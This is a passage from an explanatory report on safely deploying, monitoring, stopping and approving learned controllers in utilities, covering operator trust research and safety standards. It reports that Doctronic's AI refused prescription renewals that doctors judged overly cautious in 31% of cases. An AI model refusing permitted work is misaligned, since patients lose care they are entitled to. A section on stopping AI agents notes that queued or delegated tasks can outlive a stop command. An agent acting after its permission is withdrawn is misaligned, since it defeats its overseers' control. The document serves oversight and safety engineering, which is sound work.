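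For essential services, the better default is to freeze the weights, perhaps with a few bounded adjustments of this kind. Continuous learning of the whole network makes sense only where conditions change faster than the utility can test releases, and where the gate and fallback provide enough protection whichever version is running.

### Monitoring for drift

A frozen controller can become unsuitable because the network around it changes. The most direct check compares the network's response with the model that the gate and the proofs use. After each command, the monitoring software calculates the change that the command doesn't explain:

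r = next V − V − 0.02u

If the meters are accurate, r should stay between −0.002 and 0.002. Suppose the voltage is 1.000, the command is +0.5 and the next voltage is 1.013. Then r is 0.003, so this single reading proves that the gate's assumptions are wrong.

Other changes appear only as a pattern across many readings. If the effect of a full command falls to 0.015, a command of +0.3 raises the voltage by 0.0045 instead of 0.006. That 0.0015 difference is within the allowance for disturbances, so no single reading looks wrong. But r will tend to be negative after commands to raise the voltage and positive after commands to lower it, which ordinary disturbances would not cause.

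Engineers also need to watch for unfamiliar combinations of readings. Suppose the readings at two neighbouring substations have always been within 0.01 of each other, and one is now 0.97 while the other is 1.03. Each reading is within the tested range, but the combination is new. The cause may be a broken meter or a real change in the network, and the utility should use the fallback until it knows which.

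Engineers can also track how often the gate alters commands. If it altered two in every 1,000 during the trial, they should expect about 17 alterations a day, and a day with 40 needs an explanation. Interventions tend to cluster in bad weather, so comparing a stormy day with earlier stormy days is fairer than comparing it with the average.

A controller can also remain safe but stop being worthwhile. The ENEOS controller saved 40% in its first year compared with manual control, but after four years without it, that baseline may no longer apply. A utility can check by returning to the handwritten rule on a few randomly chosen days and comparing the results. For each kind of drift, the utility should decide in advance whether to tighten the controller's limits, return it to shadow mode or switch to the fallback. Automatic retraining is a poor response to an alarm because a faulty meter may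 have produced the data that triggered the alarm.

### Testing, releasing and rolling back new versions

Before a new version goes into service, engineers run regression tests, which check that it still handles everything the old version handled correctly. The test set should include every past failure, the listed equipment faults and a large sample of recorded readings. Engineers also need to rerun any formal verification and the timing tests.

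Averages can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a new version of the invented controller reduces switching by 5% over a million recorded readings, but in 12 of them it commands a raise when the voltage is above 1.04, which the old version never did. The utility should reject the new version and add the 12 cases to the test set. Recorded readings have the same limitation as shadow mode, because they reflect the old controller's actions, so a new version must also pass closed-loop simulations.

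Releasing a new version gradually limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. Suppose a version has a fault that appears in each district on average once in 1,000 hours. If the utility releases it in one district, it has about an even chance of seeing the fault within a month. In forty districts at once, the fault would appear about once a day. Gradual release finds the fault more slowly but puts far fewer customers at risk, and the utility can compare the new version with the old one running in other districts under the same weather.

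Engineers need to be able to roll back to the old version if the new one performs poorly. Staff at Yokkaichi are building a model to hold the liquid level within about 2% of its target, compared with 5% now, and say they can return to the current model immediately if the new one fails. To do this, a utility has to keep the complete old system, including the software, settings, model weights and the scaling applied to each reading, and it should practise switching back.

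Rolling back to the old controller doesn't help if the problem is in the network. If a new solar farm causes larger disturbances than the gate allows for, the gate's assumption is unsafe for both the old controller and the new one. The right response is to switch to a fallback that can handle the larger disturbances while engineers recalculate the gate.

### Changes that reopen the approval

Repeating every stage after every small change would discourage useful repairs, so some changes should need only tests. A reasonable rule is to reopen the original decision to trust the system only when a change contradicts an assumption in the safety case, weakens a protective layer or gives the controller more authority. The table applies this rule to the invented controller.

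| Change | What to repeat | Reopen the approval? |
|---|---|---|
| A meter replaced with the same model | Calibration and a comparison with a second meter | No |
| A new processor or arithmetic library | Timing, regression and hardware tests | No, if the results stay within the approved limits |
| New weights, same gate and fallback | Proofs, regression tests, shadow mode and gradual release | Only if the approval relied on the old weights |
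| A solar farm that raises the largest disturbance | Calculations for the gate and fallback, then closed-loop tests | Yes |
| A wider band in the gate | The full safety analysis | Yes |
| Control of a second kind of equipment | Every stage from simulation onwards | Yes |

New weights are the hardest change to classify. Wan and colleagues' view that retraining needs no new safety argument is correct only if the gate and fallback provide all the claimed safety. If the approval also relied on the old controller's clean record or on a proof about its weights, that approval does not cover the retrained controller.

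Even a small adjustment can require new review. Doctors who reviewed the cases that Doctronic's AI declined to renew judged 31% of the refusals overly cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. This may help patients, but the existing agreement rates were measured on the more cautious version. The newly approved cases would also be the ones on which the AI and its reviewers had disagreed, so they need a new period of full review.

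### Stopping an agent with tasks in the queue

Switching off a controller doesn't necessarily stop the commands it has already sent. In the earlier example of the congested communications link, the voltage is 0.96 and five commands of +1 are waiting. If an operator halts the controller's software at that point, the five commands can still reach the equipment and raise the voltage to 1.06.

The gate can prevent this if every command carries an authorisation number. When the operator presses stop, the gate changes the number it accepts and rejects any command with the old one. The utility then doesn't have to find every place where a command might be waiting. The gate has to check the number at the moment the command takes effect, because an earlier check can go out of date, as it did at AWS.

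Language-model agents make the problem harder because they can schedule later work, start other agents and pass requests to outside companies. Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist, proposes a drill for network operators in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (2026). Staff give an agent several harmless simulated changes, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update, and withdraw its permission halfway through. Someone then checks, without relying on the agent's own dashboard as proof, that the queued actions stopped, the agent's credentials no longer work, the tasks it delegated are cancelled and the logs record what happened. Tsipursky makes a similar case for water utilities in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

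Vendors have begun to sell such controls. Fortune (2026) describes a stage demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which pressing one button revoked an agent's permissions and traced its actions across every system it had touched. The attack was simulated and the vendor chose it, so a utility would still need to run the drill on its own systems.

Tsipursky also recommends credentials that expire at a set time and apply to delegated tasks too. These protect the utility if a stop message gets lost. An agent whose permission lasts 60 seconds unless the control room renews it will lose access within a minute of losing contact. But the utility has to plan for many permissions expiring at once, as the server leases did at AWS.

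In physical systems, cancelling all queued commands immediately can be dangerous. For example, an agent flushing a water main may have opened a drain valve while the command to close it is still in the queue. If the stop command deletes that step, the valve stays open and the pressure falls. The utility should therefore define safe stopping points for every multi-step task. After a stop, the agent issues no further commands, and a person or a conventional program either completes the sequence or reverses it.

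The invented voltage controller can't simply stop either, because a voltage near the edge of the band could move outside the band in one step, so the stop command must start the fallback controller in the same cycle. Some actions can't be reversed, such as a message that has already sent a repair crew to the wrong site. The log must identify these actions quickly enough for someone to phone the crew.

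The utility should run the stop drill before the controller first acts in closed loop and repeat it after every release, because a new version may queue work in places the old one never used. The drill should include a failed communications link and a task stopped halfway. Staff should record how long the last command took to stop and whether the fallback kept the equipment within its limits.

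## Preparing operators to rely on it appropriately

A stop command helps only if an operator gives it at the right time. At ENEOS Materials, operators phoned to ask if they could stop a controller that was working well, while FirstEnergy's operators kept relying on alarms that had frozen. A utility has to prepare its staff to avoid both mistakes, and telling them that the controller is good helps only with the first.

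### Confidence, calibrated trust and trustworthiness

Confidence is how sure an operator feels about a system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it performs. Operators have calibrated trust when they rely on the system as much as its performance in a given situation warrants.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is a behavior that depends on trust, workload and time. An operator may trust a controller but be too busy to switch it on. Trust can also be too high or too low. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when its automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic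 controllers and lost their benefits.

An operator's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be too high in the conditions where the system is least reliable. Suppose a version of the invented voltage controller only gives advice, and that advice is right 98% of the time in ordinary weather and 60% in storms. If 5% of cases occur in storms, the advice is right about 96% of the time overall. An operator who expects 96% every day will rely on it far too much in a storm. Lee and See therefore want trust to be specific, so that it changes with the function and the conditions.

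"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" describes three kinds of information that people base trust on. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile.

ENEOS's operators saw the controller's performance directly during the six months they spent reviewing its advice. Operators can learn much less about a neural network's process, because nobody can read its rule from the weights. But engineers wrote the runtime gate and the fallback controller, so operators can learn exactly how those work. A controller's purpose is easy to explain and worth explaining, because an operator who knows that the voltage controller is designed to avoid unnecessary switching won't mistake its inaction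 at 1.02 for a fault.

The most suspicious operators may not be the safest choice. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances, though they say this needs more research.

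### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, which includes taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched a screen for a long time may control the process like a beginner, and will have to take over when it is already behaving strangely.

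Operators' knowledge fades too, and they acquire it mainly by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. A utility that installs a learned controller now may not notice this loss until its older staff retire.

Even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for faults for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, a problem FirstEnergy ran into in 2003. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

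A good controller can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a fault pushes the invented network's voltage up by 0.001 at each step. The controller cancels it each time with a command of −0.05, and the screen shows a steady 1.00. If the equipment has 3 units of downward range left, the voltage starts to rise only when that range runs out, after 60 steps, or ten minutes. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor unusual movements of this kind and fail obviously, not gradually.

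### Experiments with students and professionals

Bainbridge's argument implies that more automation should improve ordinary work but make failures harder to handle. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The table gives each measure's average rank correlation with the degree of automation, which would be 1 if the measure always rose with more automation and −1 if it always fell.

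| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also recommends or chooses actions. The correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Rank correlations give the direction of an effect but not its size, so a utility can't use them to predict how much worse its operators would do.

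Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used only students. Of the other four, two tested military personnel on tasks outside their normal work. One tested air traffic controllers in a simulator of medium realism, where the degree of automation had no clear effect on any of the meta-analysis's six measures. The last tested airline pilots in a full simulator, where they did better at routine work with more automation.

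In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report an experiment with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of automation. Their awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

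Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation never failed in this experiment. A plant valve failed to close, but the system guiding the crews through the procedure kept working. They add that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not their values, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did increase with automation.

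The reply is right that the experiment didn't test what happens when the automation itself fails. The experiment does suggest that good automation need not make professionals worse at handling faults in the plant. For a learned controller, however, how operators handle the controller's own failures is the more important question, and a utility should assume they will find those failures difficult until drills show otherwise.

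For some purposes, students are a reasonable substitute for expert operators. *Novices as models of expert operators*, based on work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's test facility, concludes that student novices can help identify safety problems related to workload, but it leaves automation to future research. Students lack long experience of running a plant by hand, the same experience that Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

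### Recent work in grid, rail and air traffic control rooms

The European project AI4REALNET, which runs until March 2027, is developing AI assistants for electricity, rail and air traffic control. By September 2025 it had defined 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios, with procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, according to the EU's progress summary on CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The summary gives no results from operators. In *AINETUS*, a presentation on the project's software, Bessa (2026) planned to integrate the software's parts at the French grid operator RTE in April 2026.

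GridOptions, a tool already used in a control room, helps the operators of a high-voltage grid prevent overloaded lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in use at a transmission operator. The tool presents a range of plans with evidence for and against each, and the operator remains in full control. The paper says this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is plausible because an operator who has to compare plans can't simply press "accept".

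Viebahn (2025) documents a user-experience evaluation of GridOptions. Such evaluations can show whether operators find a tool clear and useful. To test whether operators notice bad advice, researchers would have to give them some, which is much easier in a simulator than on a live grid.

Operators' attitudes alone don't show whether their trust in a system is warranted. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), surveyed maritime professionals judged an AI assistant in several collision-avoidance scenarios. Their trust stayed stable, while their ratings of its explanations varied more. Stable trust is a good sign only if the assistant is equally reliable in every scenario. If its reliability varies, stable trust is the lack of specificity that Lee and See warn about. Participants also worried about over-reliance and loss of expertise.

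### Whether human approval restores determinism

Human approval doesn't make an unpredictable controller deterministic in any of the four senses, although people often propose it as the remedy. Two operators may decide differently about the same proposal, which makes the output less repeatable. An operator has no guaranteed maximum response time. Approval bounds behaviour only if the operator never approves an action outside the limits, and a runtime gate enforces those limits more reliably. A person also has no fixed version, since the same operator may be fresh at nine one morning and exhausted at four the next.

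Approval can add a different kind of check. The operator may know from a phone call that a crew is working near a line, when no sensor reports it. An action that is correct according to the data may also look odd to someone with twenty years' experience. Asking a named person to decide gives that person a reason to look closely.

Bainbridge pointed out that this check is limited when a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more information, because the person can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the utility chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear how the operator should tell which decisions to reject.

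Routine also makes operators more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and an operator reviews 50 per shift, a wrong one appears about once every 20 shifts. In the other shifts, careful checking makes no visible difference.

Requiring approval has a drawback even when the operator is attentive, because people also refuse good proposals. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and an operator catches nine of them but also refuses 2% of the good ones, or about 20. Leaving aside delay and staff time, requiring approval is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than 2.2 times as much harm as refusing a good one. If the operator starts accepting proposals routinely and catches only three wrong ones, while still refusing 2% of the good ones, that threshold rises to 6.6 times.

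Telling operators to take more time may not be enough. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) compared people making diagnoses with and without AI support, under low or high stakes. Both groups decided faster with AI support, though the high-stakes group took longer than the low-stakes group. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but less likely to adopt the AI's answer when it was right. In the high-stakes group, the link between taking longer and resisting wrong advice nearly disappeared. These are correlations from a diagnosis task, not control-room work, but they suggest that operators who take longer to approve an AI's recommendation aren't necessarily checking it more carefully.

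Approval is therefore most useful when proposals are few, there are minutes or hours to consider them, and the operator has information the AI lacks. The California ISO's overnight outage reviews meet the first two conditions fairly well and probably the third. Approval is a poor safeguard when commands come every 10 seconds, as they do from the invented controller, or when the operator sees only the readings that misled the controller. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer help worsened overall performance because operators made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer's.

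The operator's role also has to be clear. Researchers writing for BCS, Britain's Chartered Institute for IT, advise infrastructure companies to define whether the operator makes the final decision or supervises a machine that makes it. They were discussing cyber security tools, which often add to operators' workload because many operators handle security as an extra duty. The same applies to operators who have to approve AI proposals on top of a full job.

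### The time needed to take over

To take over, an operator has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the process reaches a dangerous state. Bainbridge reports that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring a controller may need about as long to reach the same understanding.

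By contrast, in the case where the invented network's equipment runs out of range at a voltage of 1.05 and damage begins at 1.10, the worst disturbance raises the voltage from one to the other in 250 seconds. If operators need 15 seconds to notice the alarm and 60 to carry out a switching operation, they have 175 seconds to understand the situation, less than a fifth of even the shorter 15-minute period.

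The operator can't work out a new plan in that time but can carry out a rehearsed one, which here would be connecting reserve equipment. Bainbridge calls this buying time. Cancelling the worst disturbance uses 0.1 units of range per step, so 15 minutes of thinking time, or 90 steps, requires 9 units, and 30 minutes requires 18.

An earlier alarm gives the operator more time than faster reactions would. If the alarm sounds when 10 units of range remain, the worst disturbance would take another 1,000 seconds to use them up, giving the operator 1,250 seconds in total, or about 21 minutes. The display would still show an acceptable voltage when the alarm sounded, so operators have to know why the alarm matters.

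Extra time to respond doesn't help operators who haven't noticed the fault. In August 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had about 50 minutes between the alarm failure and the first line trip, but they did not begin to suspect the alarms until three high-voltage lines had tripped. A watchdog timer on the alarm program would have helped them more than extra time.

Bainbridge concludes that the response to failures that develop within a few seconds must be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

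### What operators need to see

A screen that shows only the voltage and a green light gives operators little basis for trusting or doubting the system. The table lists what else the invented controller's display should include.

| Information | Example | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | Fallback controller since 14:32 | Operator and controller both correct the same error, or each leaves it to the other |
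| Current limits | Commands up to 0.15 allowed, 6 units of downward range left | Operator learns too late that the reserve is nearly gone |
| Reason for a refusal | Gate cut 0.6 to 0.15 because the true voltage may be 1.045 | Operator takes a normal correction for a fault and bypasses the gate |
| Confidence | Storm conditions, advice right in 12 of the last 20 similar cases | Operator relies on the advice as much as on a calm day |
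| Independent evidence | Second meter reads 1.038 | Operator and controller both believe a stuck meter |

The confidence figure should come from the controller's record in similar conditions, not from the model's own estimate. AI4REALNET is also developing software that predicts when an AI agent is about to fail. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to alert operators in advance when an agent has low confidence in its actions, so that they don't have to take over suddenly.

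Such warnings have to be very accurate when the controller acts often. Suppose the invented controller makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 cycles, and the warning system predicts 90% of these mistakes but also gives a false warning in 2% of the other cycles. In a day of 8,640 cycles, the system gives about eight correct warnings and 173 false ones. An operator who gets a warning every eight minutes, nearly always a false one, will soon ignore the warnings. For half the warnings to be correct, the false-warning rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

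Bainbridge also advises that operators shouldn't have to switch between screens to gather what they need for one decision, and that the most important readings should reach them through direct wiring so they remain visible if the computer fails. A display designed for normal operation can also hide the start of abnormal conditions.

### What explanations do for reliance

An explanation helps if it makes it easier for operators to tell good advice from bad. If it only makes all advice more persuasive, they will accept more bad advice too. "Raise the voltage because demand is increasing" sounds reasonable whether or not demand is increasing, but operators can check a specific claim such as "Raise the voltage because demand at these three substations rose by 4% in ten minutes."

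The evidence is mixed even for simple transparency, meaning showing operators what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency improved operators' performance when the automation controlled individual components. A further experiment did not reproduce this benefit when the automation carried out the steps of a procedure. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about assuming that the benefit extends to more agent-like systems. That caution applies to language-model agents, which may carry out a long series of steps and can describe each one fluently.

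People remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. Bainbridge therefore wondered whether operators would learn less about a process from a display that left them little to work out, and explanations that are too easy to absorb may have the same effect. A utility could reduce this risk by sometimes asking operators for their own plan before showing them the AI's.

### Practising manual control and failures

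The simplest way to keep manual skills is to use them. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. In the invented network, an operator could take over on a calm day while the voltage is between 0.97 and 1.03, with the gate still checking every command. The handwritten rule needs at most one command every 100 seconds, or about 12 in a twenty-minute practice, which a person can manage.

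This maintains routine skills but not the ability to handle emergencies. If the controller fails once a year and the control room has five crews, each crew faces a real failure about once every five years. If each crew also handled two simulated failures every three months, it would get 40 in those five years. Bainbridge called it a final irony that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training.

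A basic simulator is enough to teach operators how the process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. The trainer can use rare faults that the operators haven't seen, and some should involve the controller, such as a stuck meter that gives it false readings or a fallback that fails to start. Operators also need to practise with controller actions that are correct but surprising, or they will learn to switch the controller off whenever it does something new.

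Inserting false failures into the live system to keep people alert would be a mistake. Bainbridge warns that operators would then stop trusting the system, and with good reason, because it would perform worse.

Operators also need to learn where the model tends to go wrong. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has designed AI training for staff without a technical background in the field. In one exercise, trainees study part of a model's training data, compare cases that it classified correctly and incorrectly, and note what distinguishes them. For the voltage controller, they might sort past storms into those it handled well and those in which the gate had to intervene. This teaches them when to trust the controller, which they can't learn from an overall accuracy figure. PNNL proposes judging the training by operators' awareness and behaviour, which is a better test than whether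 they enjoyed it.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

The share of proposals that operators accept is easy to record but is a poor measure of whether their trust is calibrated. Suppose two operators each review 200 proposals in a simulator, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted, out of 180 | 180 | 172 |
| Wrong proposals accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
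| Overall acceptance | 95% | 95% |
| Over-reliance: wrong proposals accepted | 50% | 90% |
| Under-reliance: good proposals refused | 0% | 4.4% |

Both operators accept 95% of proposals, but B accepts more bad ones and refuses more good ones. More pressure to be sceptical would probably make B refuse more good proposals without catching many more bad ones, so B needs to learn to tell good proposals from bad.

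Trainers can measure reliance better by asking operators to decide before they see the AI's advice, then recording whether they change their answers. Rarely switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one indicates under-reliance, and often giving up a correct answer when the AI is wrong indicates over-reliance.

Questionnaires are a weaker measure of reliance than operators' behavior. In *Raising the Stakes*, the low-stakes and high-stakes groups gave the AI the same median trust score, 3.38, although they differed in how long they took to make decisions. A utility can still use questionnaires to find out why operators distrust a controller, while using its logs to track what they do.

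In live service, operators who approve complicated plans within seconds, or never open the second meter's reading, are probably relying on the AI too much. Frequent switches to manual on quiet days suggest they rely on it too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Each of these signs has innocent explanations, so supervisors should ask operators about them before drawing conclusions. If operators expect punishment for overriding the controller, they will stop overriding it, and the measurements will make their reliance look more appropriate than it is.

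All of these figures are imprecise because the samples are small. Operator A accepted 10 of 20 wrong proposals, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 27% to 73%. One session isn't enough to rank individual operators reliably. Results pooled over several crews and repeated every few months can show whether a new display or training course has helped, but only if each session uses new faults, since crews may otherwise remember the answers.

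## Getting approval and assigning responsibility

Before a learned controller acts in closed loop, its owner usually has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that the proofs, tests and drills justify using it. In many high-risk industries, companies do this with a safety case, which contains a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

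### A safety case for the invented controller

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to identify the major hazards and argue that it has controlled them.

For the invented voltage controller, the main claim could be that the voltage in one district will stay between 0.95 and 1.05 under stated conditions, and that an interlock will protect the equipment if those conditions stop holding. The table breaks this into smaller claims.

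| Claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commands take effect on time | Timing analysis and load tests put the whole loop at 5.4 of its 10 seconds | A link or processor can still fail |
| The gate passes only commands that keep the voltage in the band | Tests of all 22,311 combinations of reading and command | A stuck meter, or a disturbance above 0.002 |
| The fallback can take over anywhere in the band | Calculation of the worst possible next voltage | Equipment already at the end of its range |
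| Dangerous requests are rare | 30,000 failure-free hours across forty districts | Weather that those hours didn't include |
| The interlock disconnects the district at 1.10 | 300 failure-free tests, using its own meter | A power supply that it shares with the gate |
| The approved version is the one in service | Release records and a check of the installed files | Changes to the network around it |
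| Operators can connect reserve equipment in time | Timed drills with several crews | Faults that no drill has included |

The argument also has to show how these claims depend on the stated conditions. The gate's tests assume that no disturbance exceeds 0.002. Suppose the utility has three years of records and they contain no larger disturbance. By the 3/T rule, larger disturbances could still occur as often as once a year on average, so the utility can't promise in its safety case that the voltage will never leave the band. It can argue that a larger disturbance would usually do no harm, because the logs show that the learned controller keeps the voltage near 1.00 on most days. But that argument relies on the record of one version of the controller, so the utility has to revise the argument when it retrains the network.

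The stuck meter is a more serious gap because it can give the controller, the gate and the fallback a wrong reading at the same time. A second meter would narrow the gap, but the utility would then need evidence that the two meters don't fail together.

A safety case can be worthless if the people writing it assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2002 and 2005. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had missed the fire hazard behind the accident, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. An assessor of the voltage controller could reasonably start with the column of gaps and distrust a case that lists none.

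### AI in functional safety standards

IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, gives little help with AI. KAN, a German commission that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, published *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* while the standard was under revision. The assessment concluded that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI and that there were no plans for the revision to add any. The 2010 edition mentions AI mainly as a way for software to correct its own faults, and it recommends against this at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

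The international standards bodies dealt with AI in a separate technical report, TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) acknowledges that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It distinguishes three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that decides when to close a water tank's overflow valve.
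- Conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, such as the gate and interlock around the invented controller.
- AI as a tool for developing a safety function, such as a language model that drafts the gate's code.

A design that puts conventional protection around the AI is usually the easiest to get approved. The utility can apply IEC 61508 to the gate, the fallback and the interlock while making only limited safety claims about the neural network.

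A poor network still makes approval harder. IEC 61508 lets engineers judge a protective function by its chance of failing when needed only if it is needed no more than once a year. If the gate stops dangerous commands every day, an assessor will judge it by its dangerous failures per hour, as if it were part of normal control. The interlock may still qualify for the easier measure if the gate rarely lets a dangerous command through.

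AI inside a safety function is harder to justify. TR 5469 holds that engineers can show compatibility with safety requirements when a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the output. The invented controller nearly meets this condition, because one short equation describes its network. But engineers often choose machine learning because no such relationship is known, which makes compatibility hard to show. TR 5469 also warns that continued learning undermines verification.

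TR 5469 sorts AI technology into classes by how far it can comply with functional safety standards. KAN questioned this classification in the draft because the document is supposed to solve the problem that those standards don't address AI. KAN also pointed out that the classes are not based on the features of the technology itself.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to supply requirements, guidance and worked examples, but it was still a draft in 2025. Until such a specification is in use, an assessor can accept an argument based on TR 5469, but a utility can't be certified as complying with the report.

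### Nuclear power, electricity and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned the non-profit Southwest Research Institute to study gaps in how its nuclear rules cover AI. The 2024 study found that some guidance assumes a person will carry out certain actions, and that guidance on testing, critical software and training may not cover AI. Also in 2024, the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published shared principles for AI in nuclear plants. The regulators advise designers to consider the consequences of a failure together with the AI's degree of autonomy. Neither document changed the rules, so a learned controller still has to meet requirements written for other equipment, including limits on response time.

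An American nuclear plant may make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first, but not if a change could cause important safety equipment to malfunction with a result that earlier analysis didn't consider. That possibility is hard to rule out for a neural network, because nobody can list its possible errors by reading its weights. Ruling it out is easier if a simple gate limits every command, because analysts can then assume the worst command the gate allows.

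In 2024, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) published an advisory white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. NERC's reliability standards, however, are mandatory, and violations can cost a company more than $1 million a day. Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities* (2026) explains that the security standards, known as CIP, apply to entities that own or operate the bulk electric system, roughly the network at 100 kilovolts and above. If the invented controller runs a lower-voltage network, it is mainly a matter for state regulators.

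The CIP standards neither permit nor forbid AI, according to the trade site Energy Central, because NERC drafted nearly all of them before generative AI became important. A utility therefore doesn't need special permission to use a learned controller, but the controller has to meet requirements for access, monitoring and change records that its vendor may never have considered. In March 2026, NERC started a standards project prompted partly by AI. According to Climate Solutions Law (2026), the project covers data centres and other large computing loads that connect to the grid. It addresses AI's demand for electricity and doesn't regulate AI that controls the network.

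Aviation has made more progress on approving neural networks. SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, have drafted a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Its first version focuses on models that engineers train before use and then freeze. Developers have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and check the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. A utility could follow the same steps for a voltage controller. The draft fits the Nagano model better than a controller trained by reinforcement learning, because it was written with supervised learning in mind, in which each training example has a correct answer.

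Aviation regulators are more cautious about autonomy. The 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European regulator, covers AI that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The invented controller, which acts every 10 seconds without approval, would go beyond that guidance.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 creates duties specifically for AI in essential services. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

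It is debatable whether this covers the invented controller. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A network can't function without some form of voltage control, so an ordinary voltage controller seems to fall outside the category. But a controller that could damage equipment or cut off a hospital seems to meet the part of the definition about dangerous failures. The utility could strengthen its argument that the controller is not a safety component by showing that the gate and interlock keep every dangerous command from causing harm. A neural network that itself decided when to disconnect the district would almost certainly be high-risk.

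The company that supplies a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, design it for human oversight and assess whether it complies with the Act. For infrastructure, the supplier can generally do this assessment itself. The utility has to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. If the utility substantially modifies the system, it takes on the supplier's duties. Retraining the controller on local data could count as a substantial modification, so the contract should specify who may retrain it.

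The original Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the supporting technical standards were not ready. A controller bought now would probably still be in service after the later date, and its owner would have trouble reconstructing the training records, so it makes sense to require the documents in the purchase contract whichever date applies.

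### New York's inquiry into utilities' use of AI

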